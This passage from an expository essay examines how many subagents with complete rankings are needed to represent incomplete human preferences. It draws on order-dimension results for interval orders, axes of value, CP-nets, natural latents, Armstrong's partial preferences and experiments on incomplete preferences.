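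The intervals don't always fit this description, because some states are harder to judge than others of similar value. A person might value a familiar job at 49 to 51 on some scale, and a job at a new company at 20 to 90. The second interval contains the first. If we allow intervals of any length, we get the interval orders, for which no fixed number of subagents is enough.

The committee stays small if the intervals don't vary too much in length. *Dimension of Restricted Classes of Interval Orders* (Keller, Trenk and Young, 2020) proves that three subagents are enough if every interval has a length of either 0 or 1, as when a person judges some states exactly and all the others with the same imprecision. *Dimension Bounds of Classes of Interval Orders* (Biró and Wan, 2021) shows that five are enough for any two positive lengths, and that four are enough if the lengths can be anything between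 1 and 2. Biró and Wan didn't find an order of either kind that needs more than three.

If the longest interval is at most t times as long as the shortest, for t of at least 2, Biró and Wan proved that the number of subagents needed is at most

2⌈log₂ log₂ t⌉ + 4,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The limit doesn't depend on the number of states. It is 12 if some states are a thousand times harder to judge than others, and 14 if they are a million times harder.

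The proof repeatedly divides the intervals into short and long ones. If the lengths range from 1 to t, we split them at √t, so that the longest interval in each group is at most √t times as long as the shortest. In an interval order, we can combine a ranking of the short intervals with a ranking of the long ones if both respect the preferences. The same subagents can therefore handle both groups.

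That leaves the unranked pairs with one short interval and one long one. For these, one more subagent ranks the short interval higher in every such pair, and another ranks the long interval higher. Each square root therefore adds two subagents. Taking the square root of t = 65,536 four times gives 2, where four subagents are enough, so the total is 4 × 2 + 4 = 12.

Without any limit on the lengths, the number of subagents does depend on the number of states, but only very weakly. Kierstead and Trotter (2000), in *Interval orders and dimension*, quote a result that Füredi, Hajnal, Rödl and Trotter published in 1991. The largest number of subagents that any interval order on n states can need is

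log₂ log₂ n + (½ + o(1)) log₂ log₂ log₂ n,

where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. For a world with N yes/no features, log₂ n is N, so the first term is just log₂ N. With N = 1,000, the first term is about 10 and the second is about 1.7 if we ignore the o(1), which makes about 12 subagents. An arbitrary order on the same states could need about 5 × 10^300. Doubling the number of features adds only about one subagent, so interval orders easily pass the commenter's log n test.

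Kierstead and Trotter also show that an interval order needing at least 30k − 6 subagents contains every possible interval order on k states. They suspect that a much smaller number would do. Partial orders in general have no such property. For interval orders, the result means that a large committee is necessary only when a person's uncertainty about different states overlaps in every possible small pattern.

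### Recognising a single scale

The reply's writer supposed that a Lipschitz bound translates into some fact about the graph of preferences. Semiorders and interval orders have a translation of this kind. Fishburn proved that an order is an interval order exactly when it has no two ranked pairs such that neither state in one pair is ranked against either state in the other. Scott and Suppes proved that an interval order is a semiorder exactly when it has no chain of three states with a fourth state unranked against all three. We can check both conditions from a list of preferences, without knowing any values, thresholds or distances.

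The pizza agent can violate Fishburn's condition if both single-topping pizzas are also available with a free drink. It prefers pepperoni with a drink to pepperoni alone, and mushroom with a drink to mushroom alone, but it may refuse every swap between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza. These two pairs form the standard example of a violation, so no single scale can produce the agent's preferences, however imprecise its judgement.

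The combinatorial result needed for the reply therefore follows from the theorems about thresholds only if all the gaps in a person's preferences come from imprecision on one scale. The theorems don't cover someone who can tell exactly how two jobs differ in pay and free time but has no settled way of trading pay against free time.

We can extend the result to several scales if the person prefers one state to another only when it is noticeably better on every scale. We take up to three subagents for each scale and give them all a veto, so five scales need at most fifteen subagents. The extension doesn't work for someone who accepts a noticeable gain on one scale along with unnoticeable losses on the others. Over several changes, those losses can add up to a noticeable loss, so the preferences may not be transitive. Even when the extension works, it limits only the number of subagents per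 scale, and a person could have any number of scales.

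## How many subagents are needed if values run along a few axes?

If a person ranks states completely on each of k axes and accepts a change only when it worsens none of them, k subagents are enough, however many states there are. The reply under *Why Subagents?* gives a similar idea as its second reason for thinking human preferences are special, namely that people seem to divide their model of the world into a handful of axes of value. This reason supports the committee model better than continuity or limited sensitivity does. But the number of subagents also depends on how the person trades one axis against another. Someone who trades at fixed rates needs fewer subagents than axes, while someone who accepts a loss on one axis only for a generous gain on another can need more.

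### One subagent for each axis

The committee has one subagent per axis, which ranks states by that axis alone. Under the unanimity rule, the committee accepts exactly the changes that worsen no axis. Five axes with a hundred levels each give 10^10 states, and five subagents reproduce the person's preferences over all of them. A typical order on that many states would need about 2.5 billion subagents.

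The commenter's example is a person who holds both lives and beauty sacred. This person's values run along two axes, but any number of states can be mutually unranked. In general, the number of subagents needed never exceeds the size of the largest set of mutually unranked states. The commenter used the example to dismiss this upper bound. The bound is correct, but here it grows without limit while the number of subagents needed stays at two.

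If the k axes can vary independently, at least k subagents are needed. For three or more axes, the k states that are good on one axis and bad on all the others, together with the k states that are bad on one axis and good on all the others, form the standard example with m = k.

Suppose there are N goods, each either present or absent, and the person won't give up any of them for any combination of the others. Each good is an axis with two levels, so this person, like the agent that wants every pizza topping, needs exactly N subagents for 2^N states. With ten goods, this person ranks only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs of states, or 11 percent. A typical order on 1,024 states ranks more than three times as many pairs, yet it needs about 256 subagents. The 252 states with exactly five goods are all unranked against one another, so the bound that the commenter dismissed is 252 here, about 25 times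 the ten subagents needed.

Since N is log₂ n, even a person who treats every feature of the world as sacred meets the commenter's criterion. A few subagents are enough only if the person doesn't care about most features or will trade most of them for one another.

### Trades between goods

Suppose the person would trade seven of the ten goods for one another at fixed rates, as if each were worth a certain number of points, but wouldn't trade the other three for anything. One subagent can rank states by their total points from the seven goods, and each of the other three needs its own subagent, which makes four. If the person assigned points to all ten goods, one subagent would be enough.

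Willingness to trade lowers the number of subagents needed only when the rates are definite. Someone with three goods, available in any amounts, might give up one unit of any good for two units of any other, and accept only changes they could reach through such swaps. They would need three subagents if they refused all trades, but their limited willingness to trade raises the number to six.

Each of the six subagents adds up the amounts of A, B and C using different weights: (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2), (2, 2, 1), (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). These are the extreme cases when no good can count for more than twice as much as another. If someone offers four units each of B and C for five units of A, the first subagent objects because its total would change by 4 + 4 − 10 = −2, though the other five would gain.

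We can use six offers to show that no smaller committee is enough. In three, the person gives up five units of one good for four units of each of the other two. In the other three, the person gives up four units of each of two goods for fourteen units of the third. Each offer falls two units short of the two-for-one rate, and exactly one subagent objects to it. The person accepts any two different offers combined, but not the same offer twice. Let a_i be the state from which offer i leads to a fixed starting point, and let b_i be the state that offer i leads to from that point. The person accepts a change from a_i to b_j exactly when i and j differ, so these twelve states are the standard example with m = 6.

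With only two goods, indefinite rates never require more than two subagents, because all the possible weights lie between two extremes, and a change that is acceptable under both is acceptable under all the weights between them. With three goods, the possible weights can form a polygon with any number of corners, and each corner requires its own subagent.

### Firm values within groups of goods

Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, describes people whose indecision has this form. They have firm utilities for the goods within each group but no settled way to weigh the groups against one another. The weights depend on what Mandler calls a *frame*, such as the date or what the person already owns. The person counts as preferring one bundle of goods to another only if the first is at least as good in every frame and better in at least one. This is the unanimity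 rule with a subagent for each frame.

If every set of positive weights is possible, the person accepts a change only when no group's utility falls. A hundred goods in four groups then require four subagents, one for each group. If the weights are limited to a narrower range, the person needs one subagent for each extreme set of weights in that range.

With two groups, there are at most two extreme cases, however many frames there are. In one of Mandler's examples, a person values a good more when they already own a lot of it. Each amount they might own is a separate frame with its own weight on that good. But if the weights always apply to the same two utilities, two subagents represent all the frames.

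Another example is *hyperbolic discounting*, where people give extra weight to the present. Suppose a person planning ahead gives the later of two dates 90 percent of the weight of the earlier one, but only 45 percent once the earlier date arrives. They can give up one unit of utility at the earlier date to get 1.5 units at the later date. When planning ahead, they accept because they gain 0.35, but when the earlier date arrives, they refuse because they would lose 0.325. So the unanimity rule leaves the two options unranked. Two subagents are again enough, even if the person consumes thousands of goods on each date, because their utility on each date already determines how those goods compare.

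Mandler wants to rescue economic policy from this indecision. When individuals leave many bundles unranked, a huge range of distributions of goods can count as *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A planner can still find a single best distribution if they can compare people's gains within each group of goods, and if each group's utility depends only on that group's goods and rises ever more slowly as they increase. Mandler doesn't need to ask whether people divide goods into only a few groups. He argues that the early utilitarians saw people similarly, citing John Stuart Mill's view that pleasures differ in kind. That supports the picture as an interpretation of utilitarianism, but it is only weak evidence about how people choose.

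### When do preferences split into axes?

So far we have assumed that each axis has its own ranking. Economists call the underlying condition *separability* or *preferential independence*. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) introduces it with a story from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. He told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, meaning a square one of similar height, wood and price.

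To define independence, we divide a state's description into two parts, x and y. The part x is independent of y if, for all possible values,

(x₁, y₁) is at least as good as (x₂, y₁) if and only if (x₁, y₂) is at least as good as (x₂, y₂).

In other words, the ranking of x-values with y held fixed is the same whatever value y has.

Debreu showed in 1960 how much structure this condition can impose on complete preferences. Suppose a person has continuous preferences over three or more axes, each of which matters and can vary gradually. If every group of axes is independent of the rest, the person's utility has the form

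u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u_k(x_k),

with a separate term for each axis. Gorman's work of 1968 makes the condition easier to check. Under similar assumptions, if two overlapping groups of axes are each independent of the rest, so are their union and their overlap. Five axes have 30 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the group of all five. But it is enough to check the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5).

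Debreu's theorem assumes completeness, so it describes a person who needs only one subagent. That subagent's utility has a term for each axis, and the sizes of the terms set the rates at which the person trades one axis for another. Without completeness, independence implies nothing about these trades. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two features. The person prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, each with everything else equal. The best outcome is a₁b₁, but if it is unavailable, these two preferences don't determine whether the person prefers a₁b₂ or a₂b₁.

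If the person refuses every trade of this kind, we need one subagent per axis. If they accept a trade only when they gain at least two units for each unit they give up, every group of goods still satisfies independence, but three goods need six subagents. The reply's claim about axes therefore limits the number of subagents only when combined with a claim about trade-offs.

Independence fails when the value of one thing depends on another. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. The diner doesn't rank the wines independently of the soup, so wine isn't an axis. But we can replace it with how well the wine suits the soup, which the diner does rank.

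We can describe any committee's preferences with axes if we call each subagent's complete ranking of whole states an axis. An order that needs 512 subagents then has 512 axes. So the claim that human values run along axes only restricts preferences if the axes are few, or if we limit what counts as an axis.

### When one preference depends on another

Boutilier and colleagues also developed *conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets, which describe dependent preferences without redefining the features. For each feature, the person lists the other features that affect their preference about it, called its *parents*. A table then gives the feature's preferred value for each combination of its parents' values, with everything else equal.

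Suppose the diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and chooses wine to match. Changing one item at a time, each time for the better, gives this sequence of dinners:

1. Vegetable soup with white wine
2. Vegetable soup with red wine
3. Fish soup with red wine
4. Fish soup with white wine

The sequence contains every possible dinner, so the preferences are complete and one subagent is enough. If the diner ranked the wines without regard to the soup, two dinners would be unranked and the committee would need two subagents. Here, dependence between features makes the committee smaller. It also makes soup more important than wine, since the diner prefers fish soup with the wrong wine to vegetable soup with the right one.

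In a longer version, the diner also chooses a main course and prefers meat to fish. They want fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish, and the wine still has to match the soup. The improving steps among the eight dinners leave only one pair unranked: meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine. Two subagents are therefore enough.

According to *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021), a CP-net without circular dependencies can rank every pair of outcomes only if its dependencies order every pair of features by importance. The main course affects the soup and the soup affects the wine, but the main course doesn't directly affect the wine. The unranked dinners differ only in the main course and the wine.

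CP-nets can express only a small share of partial orders. The table's CP-net counts come from *Counting, Ranking, and Randomly Generating CP-nets* (Allen, Goldsmith and Mattei) and cover networks with complete preference tables and no circular dependencies.

| Yes/no features | States | CP-nets | Partial orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 219 |
| 3 | 8 | 488 | 431,723,379 |
| 4 | 16 | 481,776 | about 8 × 10^28 |
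| 5 | 32 | 157,549,032,992 | more than 10^77 |

We can check the first entry by hand. If the two features are independent, there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to choose the preferred values. If the second feature depends on the first, there are four more CP-nets, because there are two choices for the first feature and two ways for the preference about the second to reverse when the first changes. There are another four if the dependence runs the other way, which makes twelve in total. The eight with a dependence give complete rankings, as in the dinner with two items, and the other four give an order like the one on the four pizzas. With three features, CP-nets cover only about one partial order in 885,000.

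As with other small families of orders, the low count doesn't guarantee a small committee. Nobody seems to have published a general bound on the number of subagents that CP-nets need. But we can construct CP-nets for which the number grows much faster than log n.

Suppose a person always prefers to have each of twenty features, split into two groups of ten that are each numbered 1 to 10. The person wants a twenty-first feature, the extra, only when exactly five features are present in each group and the two sets of five have different numbers. Otherwise the person prefers not to have it.

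There are 252 ways to choose five numbers from ten. For each choice i, let a_i be the state that has those five features in the first group and nothing else. Let b_i be the state that has all of the first group, the five chosen features in the second group, and the extra.

If i and j differ, the person can go from a_i to b_j by improving steps. They add the five features of choice j in the second group, then the extra, which has just become desirable, and then the rest of the first group. There is no such route from a_i to b_i. The person never gives up any of the first twenty features, so the only state on the way with exactly five in each group has the same-numbered features in both, and the extra never becomes desirable. These 504 states therefore form the standard example with m = 252, and the person needs at least 252 subagents for 21 features.

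The same construction with 301 features requires about 10^44 subagents. So if one preference can depend on many features at once, the committee can be enormous even when the person ranks every change to a single feature and could state their preferences in a few sentences.

The construction does require strange preferences, because the extra has twenty parents and its table therefore has more than a million rows. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, note that researchers always assume a limit on the number of parents to keep the description compact. The example doesn't show what happens when that limit is small. According to Allen and colleagues, there is no real-world data on CP-nets, so we also can't look up how many parents people's preferences usually have.

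### Recognising two axes

Sometimes we have only a list of a person's preferences and want to know whether two axes could have produced it. Candeal (2023), in *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings*, gives a test based on the unranked pairs. With finitely many states, two subagents are enough exactly when, for each state x, we can divide the states unranked against x into two sets, F(x) and S(x), that satisfy two conditions:

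- y is in F(x) exactly when x is in S(y).
- If y is in F(x), then everything in F(y) is also in F(x).

The example of lives and beauty shows where the two conditions come from. Let F(x) contain the states with fewer lives saved but more beauty than x, and let S(x) contain those with more lives saved but less beauty. The first condition holds because if y is in F(x), then x has more lives saved and less beauty than y, so x is in S(y). The second holds because if z is also in F(y), then z has fewer lives saved and more beauty than x, so z is in F(x).

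Conversely, any division that meets the conditions gives the two rankings. One subagent ranks y below x if y is worse than x or belongs to F(x), and the other does the same with S(x). Candeal proves that both rankings are complete and free of cycles, and that they agree on exactly the original preferences.

Every partial order on five or fewer states passes the test. Some partial orders on six states fail, including the standard example with m = 3. A preference for three toppings can therefore require a third subagent only if the menu has at least six pizzas. An experiment with only five options in total can't rule out two axes, as long as people's preferences form a partial order.

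Infinitely many states can create a different problem. Suppose lives and beauty both vary continuously, and the person always prefers to save more lives, using beauty only to break ties. This is a single complete ranking, but no utility function represents it, because each of the uncountably many levels of lives would need a separate interval of numbers to leave room for differences in beauty. Two utility functions can't represent it either. For infinite sets, Candeal therefore also requires that a countable set of states separate the others in at least one of the rankings.

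Even when two subagents are enough, the preferences may not determine the subagents' rankings. One of Candeal's examples has four states, which we can treat as jobs. The person prefers job c to jobs a and b, can't rank a against b, and can't rank job d against any of the others. Here are two committees that reproduce these preferences, with each ranking listed from worst to best.

| Committee | One subagent | The other subagent |
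|---|---|---|
| First | b, a, c, d | d, a, b, c |
| Second | a, b, c, d | d, b, a, c |

The subagent that likes d best prefers a to b in the first committee and b to a in the second. If d were the only job abroad, we couldn't tell whether the person's interest in working abroad goes with whatever makes a attractive or with whatever makes b attractive, because both committees would accept and refuse the same changes of job.

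## Do human values follow the concepts people use to predict the world?

Human values seem to depend on the concepts in people's models of the world, but this keeps the committee of subagents small only if those concepts divide world states into very few kinds. If there are m kinds and the person doesn't distinguish between states of the same kind, m/2 subagents are enough, however many states there are. The reply under *Why Subagents?* gives the link between values and concepts as its third reason for thinking human preferences are special. The link would also make the claim about axes of value more definite, because each axis would have to be something people already use to explain what they see.

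### Grue

The reply's example of a property that hardly anyone cares about is "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman used in the 1950s to pose a puzzle about prediction. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next ones to be green too. But every emerald examined so far is also grue, so by the same reasoning we should expect emeralds first examined after the date to be grue, which means blue. The evidence fits both generalisations, but nobody would use the second to make predictions.

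Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't make grue artificial, because which colors need a date in their definitions depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, with blue first and green later. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green, as grue before it and bleen after it. Goodman thought "green" is the better word for predictions because people have a long record of using it to make them. The reply extends this idea from predictions to values. In its simpler version, grue things turn from green to blue in 2030, and hardly anyone wants a car that does that.

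Excluding such preferences does not reduce the number of subagents, though. Someone who only wants as many grue things as possible needs one subagent, because the number of grue things ranks every state. Swapping green and blue in every state dated 2030 or later turns any preferences about green and blue into preferences about grue and bleen. The swap only relabels the states, so the new preferences need the same number of subagents. There is therefore an ordinary order that needs just as many subagents as each contrived order the reply rules out in this way.

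### Values inside a model of the world

The idea that human values are a function of latent variables comes from Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020). These variables are things people infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. Wentworth rejects sense data as the input to human values because people also care about things they don't observe, such as whether a smiling person is really happy, or whether a genocide is taking place that no news programme has covered. He also rejects a complete physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

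People don't have to think about all these variables. Wentworth compares a person's model of the world to a computer program that can generate an infinite list but computes each entry only when needed. Someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without having thought of them, because a decision only requires comparing the things it would affect.

Wentworth's main concern is what an AI should do for a person whose concepts may not match anything real, such as someone who values the happiness of ghosts. His claim is therefore weaker than the reply's. He requires only that the things a person values appear in that person's model, while the reply expects them to help predict the world. Even grue meets Wentworth's requirement, because it is a function of colour and date, which are both in everyone's model. Excluding grue would require the separate assumption that values are a *simple*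 function of their inputs.

### Counting the kinds of state

Suppose a person's preferences depend on the world only through a summary with m possible values, and two states with the same summary are tied. We can then find a committee that represents the person's preferences over the m summaries. If each subagent gives every world state the score of its summary, the same committee reproduces the person's preferences over all n states. By Hiraguchi's theorem, it needs at most m/2 subagents when m is at least 4.

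For example, suppose 300 yes/no features describe the air in a room, which gives about 2 × 10^90 states. An arbitrary order on these states could need about 10^90 subagents. But if someone cares only whether the air is freezing, cold, comfortable, warm or hot, and whether it is fresh or stale, there are only ten summaries to rank, so five subagents are always enough. If this person ranks temperature and freshness separately and won't trade one for the other, two are enough.

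The bound rises quickly as more concepts matter, because each additional yes/no concept doubles m. With thirty concepts, the bound is about 537 million subagents. Someone in a world with 300 features could care about at most nine yes/no concepts and still be sure of needing no more subagents than there are features. With a trillion features, the limit is forty concepts. We can't improve the bound without knowing more about the person's values, because the summaries could form a standard example. If a concept is a matter of degree, like exact temperature, m is infinite unless we round.

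### Concepts that two people can share

The world might limit how many summaries are useful. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. A child who sees a few green things labelled "green" doesn't conclude that the word means grue. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that babies must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word.

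Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts can be expressed in another agent's terms. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice's latent variable is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

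The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If it is natural, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about it. Bob's latent variable must also contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, since otherwise they wouldn't be independent given its value. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's can be a function of his in both cases only if it satisfies redundancy.

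The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. We can estimate it accurately from any moderately large region of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one region gives us almost no further help in predicting the state of a distant one.

The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions do. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

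Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always satisfy some shared constraint and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents where they exist, but this is an intuition they don't prove. One reason they give is that a mind with limited capacity benefits from the smallest summary that still supports its predictions.

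The theorem also doesn't involve preferences. If people's values depended only on natural latents, one person could in principle express another's values in their own terms. But we would still need evidence that values depend only on them. Even then, the theorem doesn't limit how many natural latents there are or how people's values combine them. For example, a preference for every room to be at either 12 or 31 degrees would depend only on a natural latent, temperature.

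### All else equal

People usually compare two possibilities that differ in a few respects, taking everything else for granted, rather than whole states of the world. Stuart Armstrong calls these comparisons *partial preferences* and hopes to use them to construct a utility function for an AI to follow. In *Partial preferences and models* (2019), he divides the variables that describe a world into a foreground, y, and a background, z. A partial preference for y₁ over y₂ means that the world (y₁, z) is better than the world (y₂, z) for every z within a reasonable range. For example, someone deciding whether to run or walk home might think about how tired they are and who might see them. The distance to the space probe Voyager 2 is part of the background, unless the probe is about to hit them.

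This definition compares only two foreground values at a time, so it can't express the view that the more people smile, the better. Armstrong's next version, in *Toy model piece #1*, allows any preorder. In the cases he considers sensible, the worlds form separate chains, one for each background. He extends such preferences to a utility function over all worlds by spacing the worlds in each chain evenly around zero. If the number of people smiling can range from zero to three, the four worlds in each chain get utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3. A world that the preference doesn't compare with any other gets 0.

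A commenter pointed out that this rule can give good and bad worlds the same average utility, because it centres each chain of ranked worlds on zero. For example, one preference might rank only worlds in which everyone has food and shelter, and another only worlds of extreme poverty.

Armstrong replaced both versions in *Toy model piece #4*, which defines a partial preference as a one-to-one map between worlds that changes the feature the person cares about. For someone who thinks a larger population is better, the map takes each world to a worse one with one fewer person. Applying the map repeatedly produces a chain, and Armstrong initially defines differences in utility only between worlds in the same chain. This version doesn't require every foreground value to make sense with every background. For example, trillions of people could live in a civilisation spread across the stars but not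 in an idyllic village.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* combines a simple agent's contradictory and incomplete preferences into one utility function. The result needs just one subagent, but only because the method fills in the gaps that Wentworth wants to keep.

If we keep the gaps in a person's preferences, two subagents are enough to represent any partial preference that produces separate chains. Both rank the worlds within each chain as the person does, but one ranks the chains in some order and the other in reverse, so they disagree about every pair of worlds from different chains.

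A combination of several partial preferences can need far more subagents than any of them needs alone. The person in the earlier example with twenty-one features had one partial preference for each feature, and each needs only two subagents. But combining them and adding everything that follows by transitivity gives a result that needs at least 252. A combination can also involve more variables, since ten partial preferences with three yes/no foreground variables each can have thirty in total, which makes about a billion summaries.

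### Originals, unknowable facts and lost beliefs

People may care about differences that don't help them predict anything. The owner of the wedding ring in the earlier example may care whether it is the original, even if they could never tell. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong considers a relic, said to be part of the True Cross, that was in danger during the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could save it, but with a 10 percent chance that all of them would die. Since a perfect replica would look the same to every visitor, anyone who thinks the risk might be worth taking presumably cares about the history of this particular piece of wood, or about what believers would feel if they knew it was gone.

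A defender of the reply could answer that people use the idea that objects persist over time to make many predictions, such as where they will find their keys. The ring's owner applies the same idea in a case where it predicts nothing. This answer is plausible, but it weakens the claim, because values then follow concepts that are useful for prediction in general, even in cases where those concepts don't help. Under this answer, each treasured object also adds a yes/no variable for whether it is the original, which doubles the number of summaries, m.

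People also care about facts they can never check. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to put his name on a plaque on a spacecraft bound for interstellar space. He would care whether his name was on it, but if someone removed the plaque just before the launch, he might never know. Many facts about the past are similar, such as whether a grandparent died in pain. These cases fit Wentworth's claim, since latent variables don't have to become observable. But they don't fit the stronger claim that people value only natural latents, because nobody can work out a fact from two separate observations if it left no trace.

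Such values are also hard to detect. *The Pointers Problem* points out that if nothing a person does will affect some group of strangers, the person's choices can't reveal how much they value the strangers' happiness. A record of the changes someone accepts may therefore omit variables their values depend on, so a committee based on that record could be too small.

The person in the reply's example who stops believing in souls may have lost the value they placed on them, or may still prefer a soul at peace to a soul in torment but think neither exists. A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed a model that fits the second interpretation. The person has a fixed, rough model of the world and assigns a value to each of its states. Every more detailed theory they might come to believe includes a map from its states to the rough ones, and each detailed state has the value of the rough state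 it maps to. Learning changes which theory the person believes, but not the rough model or its values.

The rough states are summaries, so if there are m of them, m/2 subagents are enough no matter what the person later learns. But the model assumes that people never come to value anything they can't describe in terms of the original rough states.

Armstrong discusses what happens when the original terms break down in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. His example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Some of the earlier physics stayed correct after they abandoned the ether, but they had to extend the old results to a new framework. Values may need to be extended in a similar way, and the new beliefs alone don't determine what happens to an old value. For example, someone who no longer believes in an afterlife may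 still want to be buried beside their family, perhaps because the wish now depends on loyalty instead of an expected reunion.

Values may also change when beliefs don't. For example, someone can tire of a favourite song without learning anything new about it. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, notes that most models of rational action allow preferences to change only when beliefs do. It proposes a formal model in which preferences can change without any measurable change in belief, though the model is not evidence about people.

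Even where values and concepts match, the values may have come first. Gardeners have the concept of a weed because they don't want certain plants, and a botanist could describe the same garden without that concept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. In philosophy, a thick concept, such as cruelty, both describes and evaluates. If people have many concepts like these, counting only the ones they need for prediction would underestimate m.

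### One concept, many possible values

Having few concepts doesn't guarantee few summaries, because a concept can apply to many things. Suppose someone cares only about whether each person in a village of a thousand is happy. They need one concept, happiness, but it produces a thousand yes/no variables and 2^1000 summaries. The number of subagents then depends on what the person wants for the villagers.

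| What the person wants | Subagents needed |
|---|---|
| As many happy villagers as possible | 1 |
| Any rule that depends only on the number of happy villagers | At most 500 |
| More happy villagers, but never by making a happy one unhappy | 1,000 |
| Any rule at all about which villagers are happy | Up to about 5 × 10^300 |

Conversely, someone who assigned points to a million concepts and ranked states by the total would need only one subagent. So the claim that people have few concepts is separate from the claim that their values are simple. The reply is evidence only for a connection between values and concepts.

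How simple human values are affects how easily an AI can predict what people want. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx notes that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI would have to predict "seemingly complex values from a limited sample". He argues that human values have a generative structure, which would make the prediction easier. That structure wouldn't guarantee a small committee, though, since the rule in the third row of the table takes only one sentence to state and still doesn't have one.

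## What do experiments show about the form of human preferences?

Most people's choices in experiments come close to a ranking with a few gaps, and strong evidence of cycles is rare. In one large online experiment, about two in five people said at least once that they couldn't rank two simple gambles, but those were only about 3 percent of all answers. These results are compatible with a very small committee of subagents. They don't rule out a large one, because most of the experiments use too few options, or compare too few pairs of them, to show that anyone's preferences require even three subagents.

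### Telling a gap from a tie

When someone picks one of two options, we can't tell whether they prefer it, consider the two tied, or have no ranking and picked anyway. Experimenters can learn more by letting people postpone the choice for a small fee, since someone who considers the options tied has no reason to pay. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) attributes this test to Danan and Ziegelmeyer, who treat a willingness to pay as a sign that the person can't rank the options. *Are preferences incomplete?* reports a related experiment in which people chose among menus of lotteries. Two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness.

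But people might also pay to postpone a choice because they like to keep their options open. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) make this objection in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* and use a different test. It relies on the fact that a small improvement to one option will make someone who was indifferent prefer it, but may not sway someone who can't compare the two.

Each person made 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with €15 for drawing a ball of their chosen colour. Urn A had a known mixture, and its number of winning balls fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five across the choices. Urn B had the same unknown mixture throughout. People could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device. If urn B is exactly as good as urn A with 45 winning balls, it must be worse than urn A with 50. Someone who can rank every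 pair should therefore use the random device at most once.

The analysis excluded participants who made an obviously bad choice in the first or last row, such as turning down a certain win, which left 35 of the 55. Of these, 48 percent used the random device at least twice, usually in consecutive rows.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In a second experiment, a guaranteed payment of €7.50 replaced urn B, and 90 percent of the 40 people in the analysis used the device at most once. Cettolin and Riedl also considered whether people might barely notice the difference between, say, 40 and 45 winning balls. They estimated each person's sensitivity to probabilities from a separate task, and only 3 of the 17 people who used the device repeatedly were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices.

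Their explanation is that people have no single estimate of urn B's chances. Someone who thinks urn B contains between 33 and 47 winning balls, for example, can't rank it against urn A with 35, 40 or 45. If the prize for urn B rises to €20, this gap should move to rows where urn A has more winning balls. In a third experiment with a new group, significantly more people used the device at 55 and 60 winning balls, as predicted. The gap should also have widened. Average use rose from 2.1 rows to 2.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

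Some people may like to randomise, since leaving part of the decision to a fair device makes them less dependent on the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, report a further experiment that separates this taste for randomising from incomplete preferences. About half of the people with the unusual pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. Between a quarter and a third of all participants therefore appeared to have incomplete preferences.

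Two subagents are enough to represent a gap of this kind: one believes urn B has 33 winning balls, and the other believes it has 47. We don't need subagents for the estimates in between, because the value of a bet on urn B rises in proportion to its chance of winning.

### Do gaps disappear when people must choose?

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people whether they could rank pairs of gambles. The gambles paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. The 639 people in the main sample compared each of 25 gambles with two reference gambles. They could say that they preferred one of the gambles, that they ranked the two exactly the same, or that they didn't know how to rank them.

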